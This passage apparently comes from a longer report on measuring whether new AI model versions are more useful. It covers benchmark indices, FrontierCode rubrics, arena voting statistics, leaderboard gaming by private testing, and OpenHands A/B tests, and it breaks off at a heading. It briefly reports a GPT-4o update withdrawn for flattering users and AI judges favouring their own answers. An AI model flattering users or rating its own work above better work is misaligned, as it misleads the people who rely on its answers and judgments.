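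An index that mixes many subjects can produce a tie like this, because strength in mathematics raises the index but does little for someone who has to design a chart. Lee split the index by field for the previous versions in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 overall, 166 to 164, and set a record in mathematics, but trailed 164 to 167 in software engineering.

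The size of the 17-point lead is uncertain with only eleven tasks. If the difference between the two models had a standard deviation of 20 points across tasks, the 95% interval would run from about 4 to 30 points. With a standard deviation of 30 points, the interval would include zero.

In the October round, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 both averaged 65%. In the next round, a month later, GPT-6.2 Astra also averaged 65%, while Fable 5.2 averaged about 82%. If Epoch's tasks and grading stayed the same, the new Astra was no better at this work than the old one, even though it scored five points higher on the Artificial Analysis index. It was also no worse, which counts against the harshest complaints about it from launch week.

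An accept-or-reject test would not have shown Fable's improvement, since both versions failed every remaining task. Epoch's choice of tasks adds to the impression of failure. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing tasks once a model can do them keeps the test hard but discards the clearest evidence that a new version has become more useful.

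In the Remote Labor Index, human judges compare AI deliverables for freelance projects, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, with those of paid professionals. The score is the share of projects where the AI's work is at least as good. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports scores of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5 and 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5 also led on SWE-Bench Pro, so human judging and automatic grading rank the two models in the same order. The best agent at the index's launch scored 2.5%, but better harnesses account for some of the rise since then.

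All these tests use self-contained assignments. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed the Remote Labor Index and two similar benchmarks. They expect progress on these benchmarks to correlate with real usefulness, but do not think high scores would show that AI can do a whole job.

### Turning a maintainer's judgment into a benchmark

Human reviewers have to grade each new model's work from scratch. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, has a benchmark called FrontierCode in which maintainers write down their standards once so that the grading can be repeated. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presented the first version in June.

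The current version appeared in October. According to Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), more than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks based on projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. Some of their criteria are blocking, and a patch that fails any of these scores zero. Otherwise, the score is a weighted total of the rubric items, so a patch that earns 7 of 10 available points scores 70%.

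The average score is not the share of patches that a maintainer would merge. A model could score 45.5% by getting 45.5% of tasks perfectly right and failing the rest, or by passing the blocking criteria on 65% of tasks and earning 70% of the points on each of those.

The instructions are deliberately incomplete. A prompt may describe a bug in one part of the code when the same bug exists in a neighboring part, and the rubric requires the model to fix both. Other criteria cover problems that METR's maintainers complained about, such as code that doesn't follow a project's conventions. Version 2.0 has 43% more blocking criteria than the previous version, and its reference solutions change 89% more lines on average.

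Cognition checks the grader by having people and AI agents audit the prompts, criteria and reference solutions. These audits often found problems in code that the projects had already accepted. In 80% of tasks, the reference solution now differs from the change the project merged, and in one case an agent found a security hole in the project's own code. The benchmark's standard is sometimes higher than the one real maintainers applied, which is good for security but makes a low score weaker evidence that maintainers would reject the code.

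Outside confirmation is limited. Epoch AI reviews other organizations' benchmarks, and in Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* the verdict on the previous version is "Not enough info". Cognition published these scores for the two latest versions, with each model at its best effort setting:

| Model | Version 2.0 | Version 1.1 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
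| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 24.3% | 47.0% | 22.7 |
| SWE-2 | 23.9% | 50.0% | 26.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3% | 43.9% | 24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

In November Anthropic reported 49.1% on version 2.0 for Claude Fable 5.2.

### Whether the gap closes or moves

When Cognition raised its standard, Opus 5.5 lost 9.1 points and Kimi K3 lost 26.5. Someone who had found Kimi K3 far less useful than its version 1.1 score suggested would see version 2.0 as confirmation. Both versions are meant to measure whether code is fit to merge, so at least one of them misrepresents how far apart these models are.

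Cognition makes both SWE-2 and the benchmark. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) advertised a score within one point of Claude Fable 5.1 on version 1.1, but on version 2.0 SWE-2 dropped from third place to sixth. Cognition built SWE-2 by giving Kimi K3 further training, which added 5.8 points on version 1.1 and 6.2 on version 2.0. This suggests that the drop came from Kimi K3 and not from tuning SWE-2 to Cognition's own test. The old ranking was also partly luck. The main set of version 1.1 has 100 tasks, so each score could have a standard error of up to 5 points, more than SWE-2's lead over Grok 4.7.

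A gain on FrontierCode 2.0 is probably better evidence of usefulness than the same gain on SWE-bench, because FrontierCode's rubric covers many of the reasons METR's maintainers rejected working code. But the rubric can only cover faults that someone thought to write down, and it reflects the standards of large open-source projects, which may be too strict for a weekend prototype. Like SWE-bench, FrontierCode also involves no user, although Cognition calls version 2.0 its "best attempt yet to evaluate user experience".

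METR suggested in 2025 that the gap between tests and human judgment might shrink if AI models could judge qualities such as readability well enough for developers to use their verdicts in training. Epoch's finding that models rate their own output above better human work casts doubt on this approach. Training on such verdicts could produce models whose code scores well with the AI judge but still annoys maintainers.

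METR's procedure could show whether gains on FrontierCode match maintainers' judgments. Maintainers who had no part in writing the rubric would review FrontierCode patches from an old and a new model version without knowing which version produced each patch. If their acceptance rate rose along with the score, the benchmark would have closed much of the gap between its scores and maintainers' judgments. Detecting a rise of ten percentage points, from about 35% to 45%, would take around 380 patches per version, more than METR's maintainers reviewed for all five models combined.

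## Preference arenas and what their votes measure

METR's regrading relied on four maintainers and covered five models. A preference arena collects far more judgments by asking anyone who visits a website. The best-known one began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It later took the name LMArena and is now a company called Arena, which says it has tens of millions of visitors a month.

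A visitor to a preference arena types a prompt, and the platform picks two models and shows their answers side by side. The visitor votes for the left answer, the right answer, a tie or "both are bad", and only then learns which models wrote them. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the paper that introduced the method, came with a dataset of 100,000 such votes.

This design avoids two faults of launch-week posts, because voters cannot go by a model's reputation and each of them compares two models' answers to the same prompt. But the voters are still volunteers, and most of them are not doing a job that depends on the answer.

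### From votes to ratings

Arena turns votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each AI model a single number for its strength. If A has strength a and B has strength b, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(b − a))

Equal strengths give 50%. Arena publishes the strengths on a scale borrowed from chess, where a gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one. One unit of strength is 400 / ln(10), or about 174 points, and the formula becomes

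P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

If a new version has a rating of 1,500 and its predecessor 1,450, the exponent is −50/400 = −0.125. 10 to that power is 0.75, so the new version should win 1/(1 + 0.75) = 57% of the votes that pick a winner and lose the other 43%.

| Rating lead | Expected win rate |
|---|---|
| 3 points | 50.4% |
| 10 points | 51.4% |
| 50 points | 57.1% |
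| 100 points | 64.0% |
| 400 points | 90.9% |

The ratings of two versions can be compared even if voters never see them side by side. If the new version beats some third model 60% of the time and the old one beats it 55% of the time, the formula predicts that the new version would win about 55% of direct contests. This greatly reduces the number of votes needed, but it assumes that one number is enough to describe a model. A version that has improved at code and become worse at letters may get the same rating as before, even though people who use it for either task would be right to say that it had changed.

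### Style control

In August 2024 the arena's operators had an awkward ranking to explain. GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, stood very high, and Claude stood lower than people's experience suggested. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, tested whether the way answers looked was responsible. They added four features to the regression that estimates the ratings: the length of the answer and its numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. With length alone, the model is

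P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(b − a − g × z))

where z = (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B), and the votes determine g along with the strengths. Dividing by the total length makes the difference proportional. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens count as nearly equal (z = 0.02), while answers of 20 and 40 tokens do not (z = 0.33). The regression can tell length from strength because a model's answers vary in length from one prompt to the next.

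Longer answers alone can raise a new version's rating. In a hypothetical upgrade, the new version's answers are no better in substance but twice as long, so z is 1/3. If g is 0.75, length adds 0.25 to the new version's strength, so it wins 56% of votes against the old one and its rating rises by 43 points. With style control, the estimated gain is zero.

On the real data, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved into a tie for first. Length had by far the largest effect. Chen, Chiang and colleagues later extended the method to emoji and emotional tone in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*

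The correction can also go too far. When an answer is longer because it contains working that the reader needs, the regression subtracts real quality along with padding. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and hope to run randomized trials to measure the effect of length and formatting. Two versions are best compared on ratings both with and without style control. If the new version leads only without style control, the gain may be mostly in presentation.

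### Errors that voters miss

Style control does not correct for false statements in well-written answers. In July 2026 Arena used AI search agents to check more than 1.3 million factual claims from about 130,000 of its text contests. The agents judged 87% of the claims true, and the average answer contained five claims. If errors were independent, about half of five-claim answers would include at least one false claim, and few voters would look it up.

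Models that won more votes were only slightly more accurate. Across versions, preference scores rose for nearly every company, but only OpenAI's flagship models also became steadily more accurate. Google's older Gemini 2.5 models were still its most factual, and Grok 4.1 was much less accurate than Grok 4. The arena's own data therefore show voters repeatedly preferring upgrades that were no more accurate. The AI checkers will have made some mistakes, and Arena's scoring never penalizes a model for making no claims, so an evasive version could look accurate.

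*Why machines will still not rule the world*, a critique from October 2026, argues that a high place in such a ranking shows how well a model's answers persuade average users on everyday questions, not how well it handles long tasks that have consequences. This is close to true of the ordinary chat arena. A voter can judge tone, layout, and whether an answer addresses the question, and can continue the conversation for a few turns before voting. But someone who asks for a database script and votes for the tidier one does so without learning which script would fail on their company's data, and the arena has no way to collect a second vote a week later.

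### Llama 4 Maverick and private testing

Companies can also tune a model to win votes. In early April 2025 Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on LMArena's leaderboard. *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, a news article, reports that users who tried the model were puzzled because it seemed worse than models ranked below it. The leaderboard had ranked "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", a version that Meta had customized to appeal to human voters, rather than the model that Meta had released. In a statement that the software developer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced, LMArena said that Meta should have made this clearer. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the contests, added the released model to the arena and tightened its rules.

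In this case the users' complaints were accurate, and the rating was for a different product. Tuning a model to please people can also make the product worse, as OpenAI found that same month when it withdrew an update that made GPT-4o flatter users.

Three weeks later, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, argued that the episode was part of a wider pattern. The researchers came from Cohere Labs, a research group at a company that competes on the leaderboard, and from several universities and institutes. They made three main criticisms:

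- **Private testing.** A few companies tested many unreleased variants and published only the best result. Meta tested 27 in the month before Llama 4.
- **Unequal sampling.** The arena showed some companies' models far more often than others. The Decoder reports maximum rates above 34% for Google and OpenAI. More appearances bring a company more data on what voters like.
- **Silent removal.** Of 243 models, 205 had stopped appearing, but the arena had officially marked only 47 as retired. Removing a model also removes a common opponent through which older and newer versions can be compared.

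LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes much of this. LMArena says that any company could test as many variants as capacity allowed, and that it had tested nine for Cohere. It says it showed the best models more often to give visitors a better experience. It also rejects the claim that training on arena data could more than double a model's performance on the arena, because that experiment used a separate 500-question benchmark with an AI judge.

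The sharpest disagreement was over how much private testing helps. Singh and colleagues estimated from a simulation that choosing the best of ten variants could add about 100 points. LMArena replied that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores, and that the real effect was about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes and shrank as new votes came in.

A rough calculation suggests that the two sides were measuring different things. With 3,000 votes per variant, the chance error in a rating is about 6 points, so the highest-rated of 50 identical models would score about 14 points too high. That is close to LMArena's figure. To gain 100 points by picking the best of ten, a company would need variants whose ratings typically differ by about 65 points, far more than chance would produce. Voters would consistently prefer some of those variants to others, so the winner would keep its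 lead in a new round of voting. LMArena calls this a real improvement in the model. Voters do prefer the chosen variant, but they also strongly preferred a version of Maverick that Meta's users did not find useful.

Even the smaller estimate matters when a version scores only slightly higher than its predecessor. If a company tested one variant of its old model and 50 of its new one, a 10-point gain could come entirely from choosing the highest-scoring of the 50.

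LMArena promised to mark retired models. It also promised that if a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would label the score provisional until 2,000 new votes had arrived. It has since made much of its method public, releasing its ranking software in December 2025 and its full history of leaderboards in April 2026. It now also sells evaluations to the companies it ranks, which creates a new conflict of interest. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reports that this service had reached $100 million in annualized revenue by June.

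### Voters who become harder to please

People who complain that a model has become worse may have changed themselves. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, looked for this in 1.26 million arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024. They kept only contests between models that could not have changed, such as dated releases and models with published weights, and tracked the votes on each pair over time.

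The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% over the whole period, and for the same pair of unchanged models it rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Fourteen pairs had plenty of votes in both 2023 and 2024, and the share rose in every one, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. It also rose among people the researchers could follow for at least a month, so the change did not come only from new and fussier visitors. Harder prompts seem to explain little of the increase, which was still 1.57 points a month after the researchers controlled for the prompt's language, content, difficulty and length. However, the researchers had no access to the prompts, and they identified voters by network address, which several people may share.

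Over seven months in 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner changed by 0.00 points a month. The 95% interval for the total change was −1.9 to +1.9 points.

Across all contests, voters rejected both answers 19.4% of the time in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024. The rejection rate barely changed even though the models had improved so much over those 15 months that an average August 2024 model would have scored about 78% against an average May 2023 model. If other users behave like arena voters, a person who honestly reports that a new version is "no more useful than the last one" may have expectations that rose as fast as the models improved. A side-by-side vote between the two versions is a good check because it doesn't depend on what the person remembers or expects.

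### Successive versions in the main arena

The top ten models on the text leaderboard of early September 2026 were within 15 points of each other, so the first should win about 52% of its contests with the tenth. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) lists Claude Fable 5 first with 1,507 points, Claude Opus 4.6 second with 1,505 and the newly added Claude Fable 5.1 third with 1,504. On that week's coding leaderboard, Opus 4.6 and its successor Opus 4.7 tied at 1,552, with Fable 5 one point behind.

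Taken at face value, the votes show no improvement from Opus 4.6, released in February, to Fable 5.1, released seven months later. A shortage of votes can't fully explain this, since Fable 5 had about 27,000 and Opus 4.6 about 72,000. If the errors in their scores are independent, the 95% interval for Fable 5's lead runs from about −4 to +8 points, which rules out a win rate above roughly 51% against Opus 4.6. Fable 5 also costs twice as much per token.

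Epoch AI scored Opus 4.6 at 155.6 on its Capabilities Index and later scored Fable 5.1 at 164. The interval around the Opus score reaches up to 163, so the size of the gain is uncertain, but benchmark scores do seem to have improved more than text votes. This gap in chat may be due more to the prompts than to the models. When two models both answer an everyday question well, voters choose on taste, so a better model has little chance to show its advantage.

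To detect a true lead of 10 points between neighboring versions with 80% power, an arena needs about 9,500 direct votes that pick a winner. About 64% of the votes that Chen, Zheng and Zhu studied picked one. At that rate, the arena would need almost 15,000 contests between the two versions. Contests against opponents they share can supply some of this information, if the arena keeps those opponents.

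Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) explains that since May 2026 the ratings have also included votes from people who were chatting with one model when the site offered them two answers. These conversations are longer and harder, and more of them involve code. They also introduced new biases, because voters favored the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one they had been chatting with. Arena corrects for both biases in its regression. Even so, ratings from April and October come from different mixtures of prompts, so a comparison of versions should use scores from the same day.

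New versions may also have a score before many people have voted. In July, Arena introduced automatic ratings as a stopgap while votes accumulate. Arena has separately found that AI judges prefer their own answers 70% more often than people prefer those same answers, which is a reason to wait for the human votes.

### Votes inside a code editor

*Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) collected votes from programmers during their own work, through an extension for the editor Visual Studio Code. The extension shows two code suggestions, one above the other. The programmer votes by accepting the top one with tab or the bottom one with shift and tab, or can ignore both and keep typing. In three months, 1,642 users cast 11,604 votes on ten models.

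The resulting ranking correlated at 0.62 with Chatbot Arena's coding ranking and at 0.48 with its general ranking. Its correlations with three static coding benchmarks were between −0.15 and 0.10. Small models in particular did better on the benchmarks than in programmers' votes. Chi and colleagues conclude that human votes capture qualities the benchmarks miss.

That may well be true, but ten models are too few to establish it. The 95% interval around 0.62 runs from about zero to 0.9, and the one around 0.10 from about −0.6 to 0.7. The study also compared different models at a single point in time, so it cannot show whether programmers notice when a new version gains ten benchmark points.

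When the researchers separated votes on web or server programming from votes on algorithm design, 31% of the possible comparisons between models changed substantially, compared with about 7% when they split the votes by programming language. A team that builds websites and a team that writes algorithms could therefore rank two versions differently without either being wrong.

The votes came from real projects, unlike most votes in a chat arena, but the median programmer decided within seven seconds of seeing the suggestions. The researchers did not track whether the accepted code survived. The extension waited for both models to finish before showing either suggestion, so that speed would not influence the choice. This made the comparison of code fairer, but it means the votes don't measure whether a new version is faster.

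### From votes to whole sessions

By 2026 many programmers were handing whole jobs to agents, so a vote on two short answers was a poor fit for their work. Agent Arena, which opened in June 2026, randomly assigns a model to each session and records what happens as the user works with it, instead of asking for a side-by-side vote. Random assignment keeps people from saving the stronger model for harder jobs.

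The index now combines four signals: whether users confirm that the task is done, whether they praise or complain, how well the model responds to correction, and how often it makes mistakes in the commands it runs. Until September, the correction signal measured only how often a model fixed a mistake after the user pointed it out. It did not credit a version for making fewer mistakes, so it could have missed an improvement that users would value. Arena now scores every turn it can judge.

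Versions differ more clearly here than in the text arena. In August Claude Opus 5 scored 12.2% above the average model and its predecessor Opus 4.8 scored 9.8% above, according to Arena (2026). Arena's *Coding Index* (2026), which covers coding sessions, allows a comparison of two more recent upgrades as of November 22:

| | Coding Index | Task completion | Median cost per task | Median time per task |
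|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1,263 | 1,243 | $16.98 | 29.8 min |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1,487 | 1,338 | $33.11 | 1 hour |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,279 | 1,298 | $13.43 | 26.7 min |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1,313 | 1,277 | $5.53 | 19.1 min |

Fable 5.2 is well ahead of Fable 5.1 on both measures. GPT-6.2 Astra has a higher index than GPT-6 Astra but a lower score for completed tasks. Its gain in the index must come from the other signals, including reliable commands, which a user may never notice. Arena shows no confidence intervals on this page, so the 21-point fall in task completion could be chance. The win-rate formula does not apply to these scores because they do not come from head-to-head votes.

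The pattern matches Epoch AI's test on its own staff's work, where Fable improved and Astra did not. Epoch used expert graders, while Arena used sessions with members of the public, so a shared flaw is unlikely to explain the agreement. Users of GPT-6.2 Astra paid less than half as much per task as with its predecessor and waited about eight minutes less, but the index doesn't include price or waiting time.

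## Ratings and controlled comparisons inside a product

Agent Arena assigns models at random to people who visit its site. A company can do the same with its own customers while they work on their own projects, by running an A/B test. It randomly assigns version A or version B to each new session, keeps the rest of the product the same, and asks the user to rate the work when the agent stops. With enough sessions, both versions should receive equally hard tasks and equally demanding users. A clear difference in ratings then comes from the version, provided that users of both are equally likely to leave a rating.

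### The OpenHands study

Chen and colleagues ran tests of this kind on OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, and published the results at the ICML machine learning conference in 2026. Their data cover about 36,000 sessions by 15,000 users. They assigned a version to each conversation, so the same person could use both.

Whenever the agent finished a piece of work and stopped, the chat window prompted the user for a rating of one to five stars. If a session had several ratings, the researchers averaged them. Users rated 1,747 sessions, about 5%, and gave an average of 4.07 stars.

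Two of the tests changed only the model. The first compared Claude Sonnet 4 with its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the second compared GPT-5 with Sonnet 4. In the paper's text, satisfaction was 5.86% higher with Sonnet 4 than with 3.7, and 7.8% lower with GPT-5 than with Sonnet 4. A third test, which had the agent show users a written plan, raised satisfaction by 3.1%. The appendix gives slightly different figures for the two model tests, along with 95% intervals:

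| Change | Real ratings only | With predicted ratings added |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Sonnet 4 | +3.9% (−4.0 to +11.8) | +5.0% (+2.0 to +8.1) |
| Sonnet 4 to GPT-5 | −7.5% (−13.6 to −1.3) | −6.9% (−11.6 to −2.1) |
| No plan to visible plan | +5.3% (−0.3 to +10.9) | +3.1% (+1.4 to +4.9) |

GPT-5 scored higher on six of the seven coding benchmarks the researchers used for comparison, yet users rated it lower. This rank reversal appears in the real ratings alone. A fall of 7.8% is roughly 0.3 to 0.4 stars, depending on whether the percentage refers to the average rating or the whole scale.

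The ratings don't show why users liked GPT-5 less. Cost is an unlikely reason, since the average conversation cost $2.97 with GPT-5 and $3.05 with Sonnet 4. Speed may be a reason, because the researchers ran GPT-5 at high reasoning effort, which tends to mean longer waits. Code quality may be another, since METR's maintainers also rated GPT-5's code well below a Claude model's. All the OpenHands sessions used the same harness, and GPT-5 might have done better in a different one.

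### What users did during the sessions

Chen and colleagues also looked for signs of dissatisfaction in users' behavior. They report that users sent 32% fewer messages to GPT-5 and that sessions had 16% fewer code pushes (uploads of finished changes to a shared project), and they suggest that users gave up on the agent sooner.

The appendix gives somewhat different numbers. Messages per session fell 29%, from 19.2 to 13.5. The share of sessions with a push fell 16 percentage points, from 61% to 45%, a relative drop of about a quarter.

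A drop in messages is ambiguous, because a user might also write less when the agent needs less correction. In the planning test, sessions with a visible plan averaged 13.2 messages, against 19.2 without one. (This is an increase according to the paper's text, but a decrease according to its table.) A drop of about six messages went with lower ratings in one test and higher ratings in the other. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, studied a coding assistant inside Google and found that unhappy conversations averaged about ten turns, compared with six for happy conversations and four for neutral ones.

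The fall in pushes is better evidence that less work got finished. Of the 13 behaviors the appendix compares between the two models, only this one would remain statistically significant after a standard correction for running 13 tests.

GPT-5 even did better on some of the other behaviors. It misunderstood what the user wanted in 18% of sessions, against 28% for Sonnet 4, and left work incomplete in 35%, against 46%. An AI model found these problems by reading the users' messages, so it may have found fewer with GPT-5 because GPT-5's users wrote less.

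### Whether ratings and benchmarks moved in opposite directions

The paper makes a further claim, that the differences in ratings between Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 are "anti-correlated" with the differences in benchmark scores across seven types of task. Chen and colleagues kept this claim in their conference abstract. As mentioned earlier, the paper's printed data give a correlation of about +0.30, not the −0.18 stated in its table. (Its text has a third figure, −0.11.)

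The true correlation could be positive or negative in either case, because the 95% interval runs from about −0.59 to 0.86 around +0.30 and from about −0.82 to 0.66 around −0.18. With seven data points, a correlation has to be above roughly 0.75 or below roughly −0.75 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. If the true correlation were 0.3, a study would need about 85 types of task to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

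The estimates for individual task types are also imprecise. The researchers required at least 35 ratings for each type. With 150 real ratings per model, the interval for the overall difference extended about 6 points in each direction; with 35, it would extend about 13. Differences such as +4.0% for testing code and −4.6% for administrative tasks could easily be due to chance.

On four of the seven types of task, the model with the higher benchmark score also had the higher user rating. On the other three, GPT-5 had the higher score and Sonnet 4 the higher rating. The gap was widest for writing programs from scratch, where GPT-5 scored 19 points higher than Sonnet 4 on the benchmark but users rated it 17.9% lower.

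The overall rank reversal still holds after these corrections, because it depends only on the average rating and on which model led most of the benchmarks. The anti-correlation, in which GPT-5's ratings were worst where its benchmark lead was largest, no longer holds. It would have been a much stranger finding than a model that scores well but is less pleasant to use.

### Filling in the missing ratings

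When 95% of sessions have no rating, it is tempting to have a machine guess the missing ones. Treating the guesses as real ratings would be a mistake, since any error in the guessing would go straight into the result. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, proposed a way to use such guesses while correcting for their errors. Chen and colleagues used a later version, *PPI++* (2023), which estimates the average rating of each model version as

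average real rating + λ × (average prediction for unrated sessions − average prediction for rated sessions)

Suppose that 150 rated sessions average 4.0 stars. The predictor, which uses only what happened in a session, gives those sessions an average of 3.9 and gives 3,000 unrated sessions an average of 3.7, which suggests that the unrated sessions went a little worse. The method therefore lowers the estimate by 0.2 stars multiplied by λ, the weight given to the predictions. The estimate is 3.8 if λ is 1 and 3.9 if λ is 0.5. The method chooses λ to make the estimate as precise as possible, so useless predictions get a weight near zero. If the predictor is always half a star too high, the estimate is unaffected, because the same error appears in both averages and cancels out.

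The gain in precision depends on r, the correlation between predicted and real ratings. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, show that with the best λ and a very large pool of unrated sessions, the variance of the estimate is

(s² / n) × (1 − r²)

where s is the standard deviation of the ratings and n is the number of real ones. The same factor applies to each version when a study compares two. A confidence interval shrinks with the square root of the variance, so its width is multiplied by √(1 − r²).

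Chen and colleagues trained their predictor on 15 features of a session, such as the tone of the user's messages and whether the agent pushed code. The best version was a random forest, which averages the output of many decision trees. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.29 with real ratings, so the intervals should be √(1 − 0.29²) = 0.957 times as wide, or about 4.3% narrower. With the predictor, 150 ratings would give intervals about as narrow as 164 ratings would without it.

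### Why the reported gain is too large

The paper reports that its intervals narrowed by 39.5% on average, about nine times as much as the formula allows. Its appendix makes it possible to look for the reason, because it repeats the calculation with two other predictors:

| Predictor | Correlation with real ratings | Narrowing by the formula | Average narrowing reported | Largest narrowing reported |
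|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.24 | 2.9% | 4.0% | 5.5% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.27 | 3.7% | 19.0% | 50.9% |
| Random forest | 0.29 | 4.3% | 39.5% | 65.0% |

The three predictors are almost equally good at predicting ratings, so they should narrow the intervals by almost the same amount. Logistic regression, the simplest, narrows them by close to the amount the formula predicts, while the two built from decision trees narrow them by far more.

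Chen and colleagues say the narrowing varies between tests because the predictor explains some sets of sessions better than others. But the test with 65% narrowing would need a correlation of about 0.94, which is hard to reconcile with the overall correlation of 0.29.

Overfitting is a likelier explanation. A random forest can nearly memorize the sessions it was trained on. It might predict 1.6 stars for a one-star session if that session was in its training data, and 3.7 if it was not. The researchers measured the correlation of 0.29 on sessions held out of training. If they then calculated the intervals with a forest trained on all the rated sessions, its predictions for those sessions would look too accurate and the intervals would be far too narrow. Logistic regression with 15 features can memorize very little, which would explain why its results look normal. The researchers used one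 shared predictor for all their tests, which fits this explanation, but they do not confirm it.

Statisticians know this problem well. *Predictions as Surrogates* (2025) warns that fitting a model and drawing conclusions on the same data can make the model's predictions for labeled cases quite different from its predictions for unlabeled ones. The usual remedy is to divide the rated sessions into, say, five groups and predict each group's ratings with a model trained on the other four. In *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, Zrnic and Candès (2023) developed a version for studies that, like this one, have to train their predictor on the same few labels they want to analyze.

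If the true narrowing is about 4%, GPT-5's deficit is the only one of the three effects in the table of results that remains statistically significant. The benefit of showing a plan becomes uncertain, and so does Sonnet 4's gain over 3.7. The interval for that gain would extend about 7.6 points in each direction, so it would include zero whether the estimate is 3.9% or 5.0%. The published interval of +2.0% to +8.1% is therefore weak evidence that users noticed the upgrade to Sonnet 4.

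Better predictions would help, but they are hard to get. Under the formula, a 39.5% narrowing would require a correlation of about 0.8. When Chen and colleagues also had three AI models from 2025 judge user satisfaction from whole sessions, the correlations were between 0.14 and 0.23. AI judges can also miss improvements that users asked for. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), models that received users' feedback resolved 9% to 32% more cases than models without it, yet AI judges frequently preferred the answers written without feedback. *No Free Lunch* (2025) shows that adding predictions can even make an estimate less precise when the correlation is weak and real ratings are few.

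### Who leaves a rating

Predicted ratings also cannot correct for a biased sample. The formula assumes that the rated sessions are a random sample of all sessions, but users choose whether to rate.

Very few users rate the answers they get. In the Google study, Nam and colleagues followed 372 developers for nine weeks in 2025. Every answer had thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, but the developers used them on 0.6% of turns and in 2% of conversations. At the 2% rate, it would take about 28,000 conversations per version to collect 565 rated ones, enough to detect a difference of 0.2 stars between versions.

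Random assignment does not guarantee that the same kinds of users rate both versions. In this invented example, each version handles 10,000 sessions. The new version is worse, and its unhappy users tend to close the window instead of complaining:

| | Good sessions | Bad sessions | Ratings after good sessions | Ratings after bad sessions | Good sessions among those rated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
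| Old version | 6,000 | 4,000 | 240 (4%) | 320 (8%) | 43% |
| New version | 5,000 | 5,000 | 200 (4%) | 100 (2%) | 67% |

The company would conclude that the new version is much better. The warning sign is the drop in the overall rating rate from 5.6% to 3.0%. Any report of an A/B test should therefore give each version's rating rate. In the OpenHands study, if people who gave up on GPT-5 also left without rating it, GPT-5's true deficit would be larger than measured.

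Researchers disagree about which users are more likely to respond. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) assumes that dissatisfied users leave more feedback. It proposes calculating the share of positive feedback within each topic and weighting each topic by its share of all sessions. This works if, say, people who ask about databases leave ratings more often than people who ask about web pages. It would not help in the example above, where happy and unhappy users with the same kind of task differ in how often they leave ratings.

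Results also depend on how feedback is collected. OpenHands users gave an average rating of 4.07 out of 5 stars. Nam and colleagues instead used an AI model to judge the tone of what developers typed after each answer, and found about seven times as many negative messages as positive ones. This doesn't necessarily mean that most answers were bad, because developers have more reason to complain, which can improve the next answer, than to offer praise. *Understand User Opinions of Large Language Models* (2025) found that users were more lenient when they rated a model explicitly than when they discussed it in an interview. A change between versions on the same scale in the same product is therefore more informative than a single score.

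Tone gave a positive or negative signal on about 8% of turns, more than 13 times as many as the buttons did. It is a rough measure, since the AI model agreed with human readers on tone only 75% of the time. Developers whose messages were more negative in the first weeks were slightly less likely to return later, with a correlation of 0.15, so tone explains about 2% of the variation in who came back.

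Some of the OpenHands researchers have since turned to other measures. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, call star ratings subjective and noisy, because users may click by accident or discover a bug only after rating the work. They trained a model to predict what happened to the agent's code, mainly how much of it remained in the final merged change. Given one success and one failure from real use, models trained only on benchmark runs ranked the success higher 45% to 48% of the time, slightly worse than chance. The differences between success and failure on those benchmarks therefore seem to be a poor guide to which code people keep.

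### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

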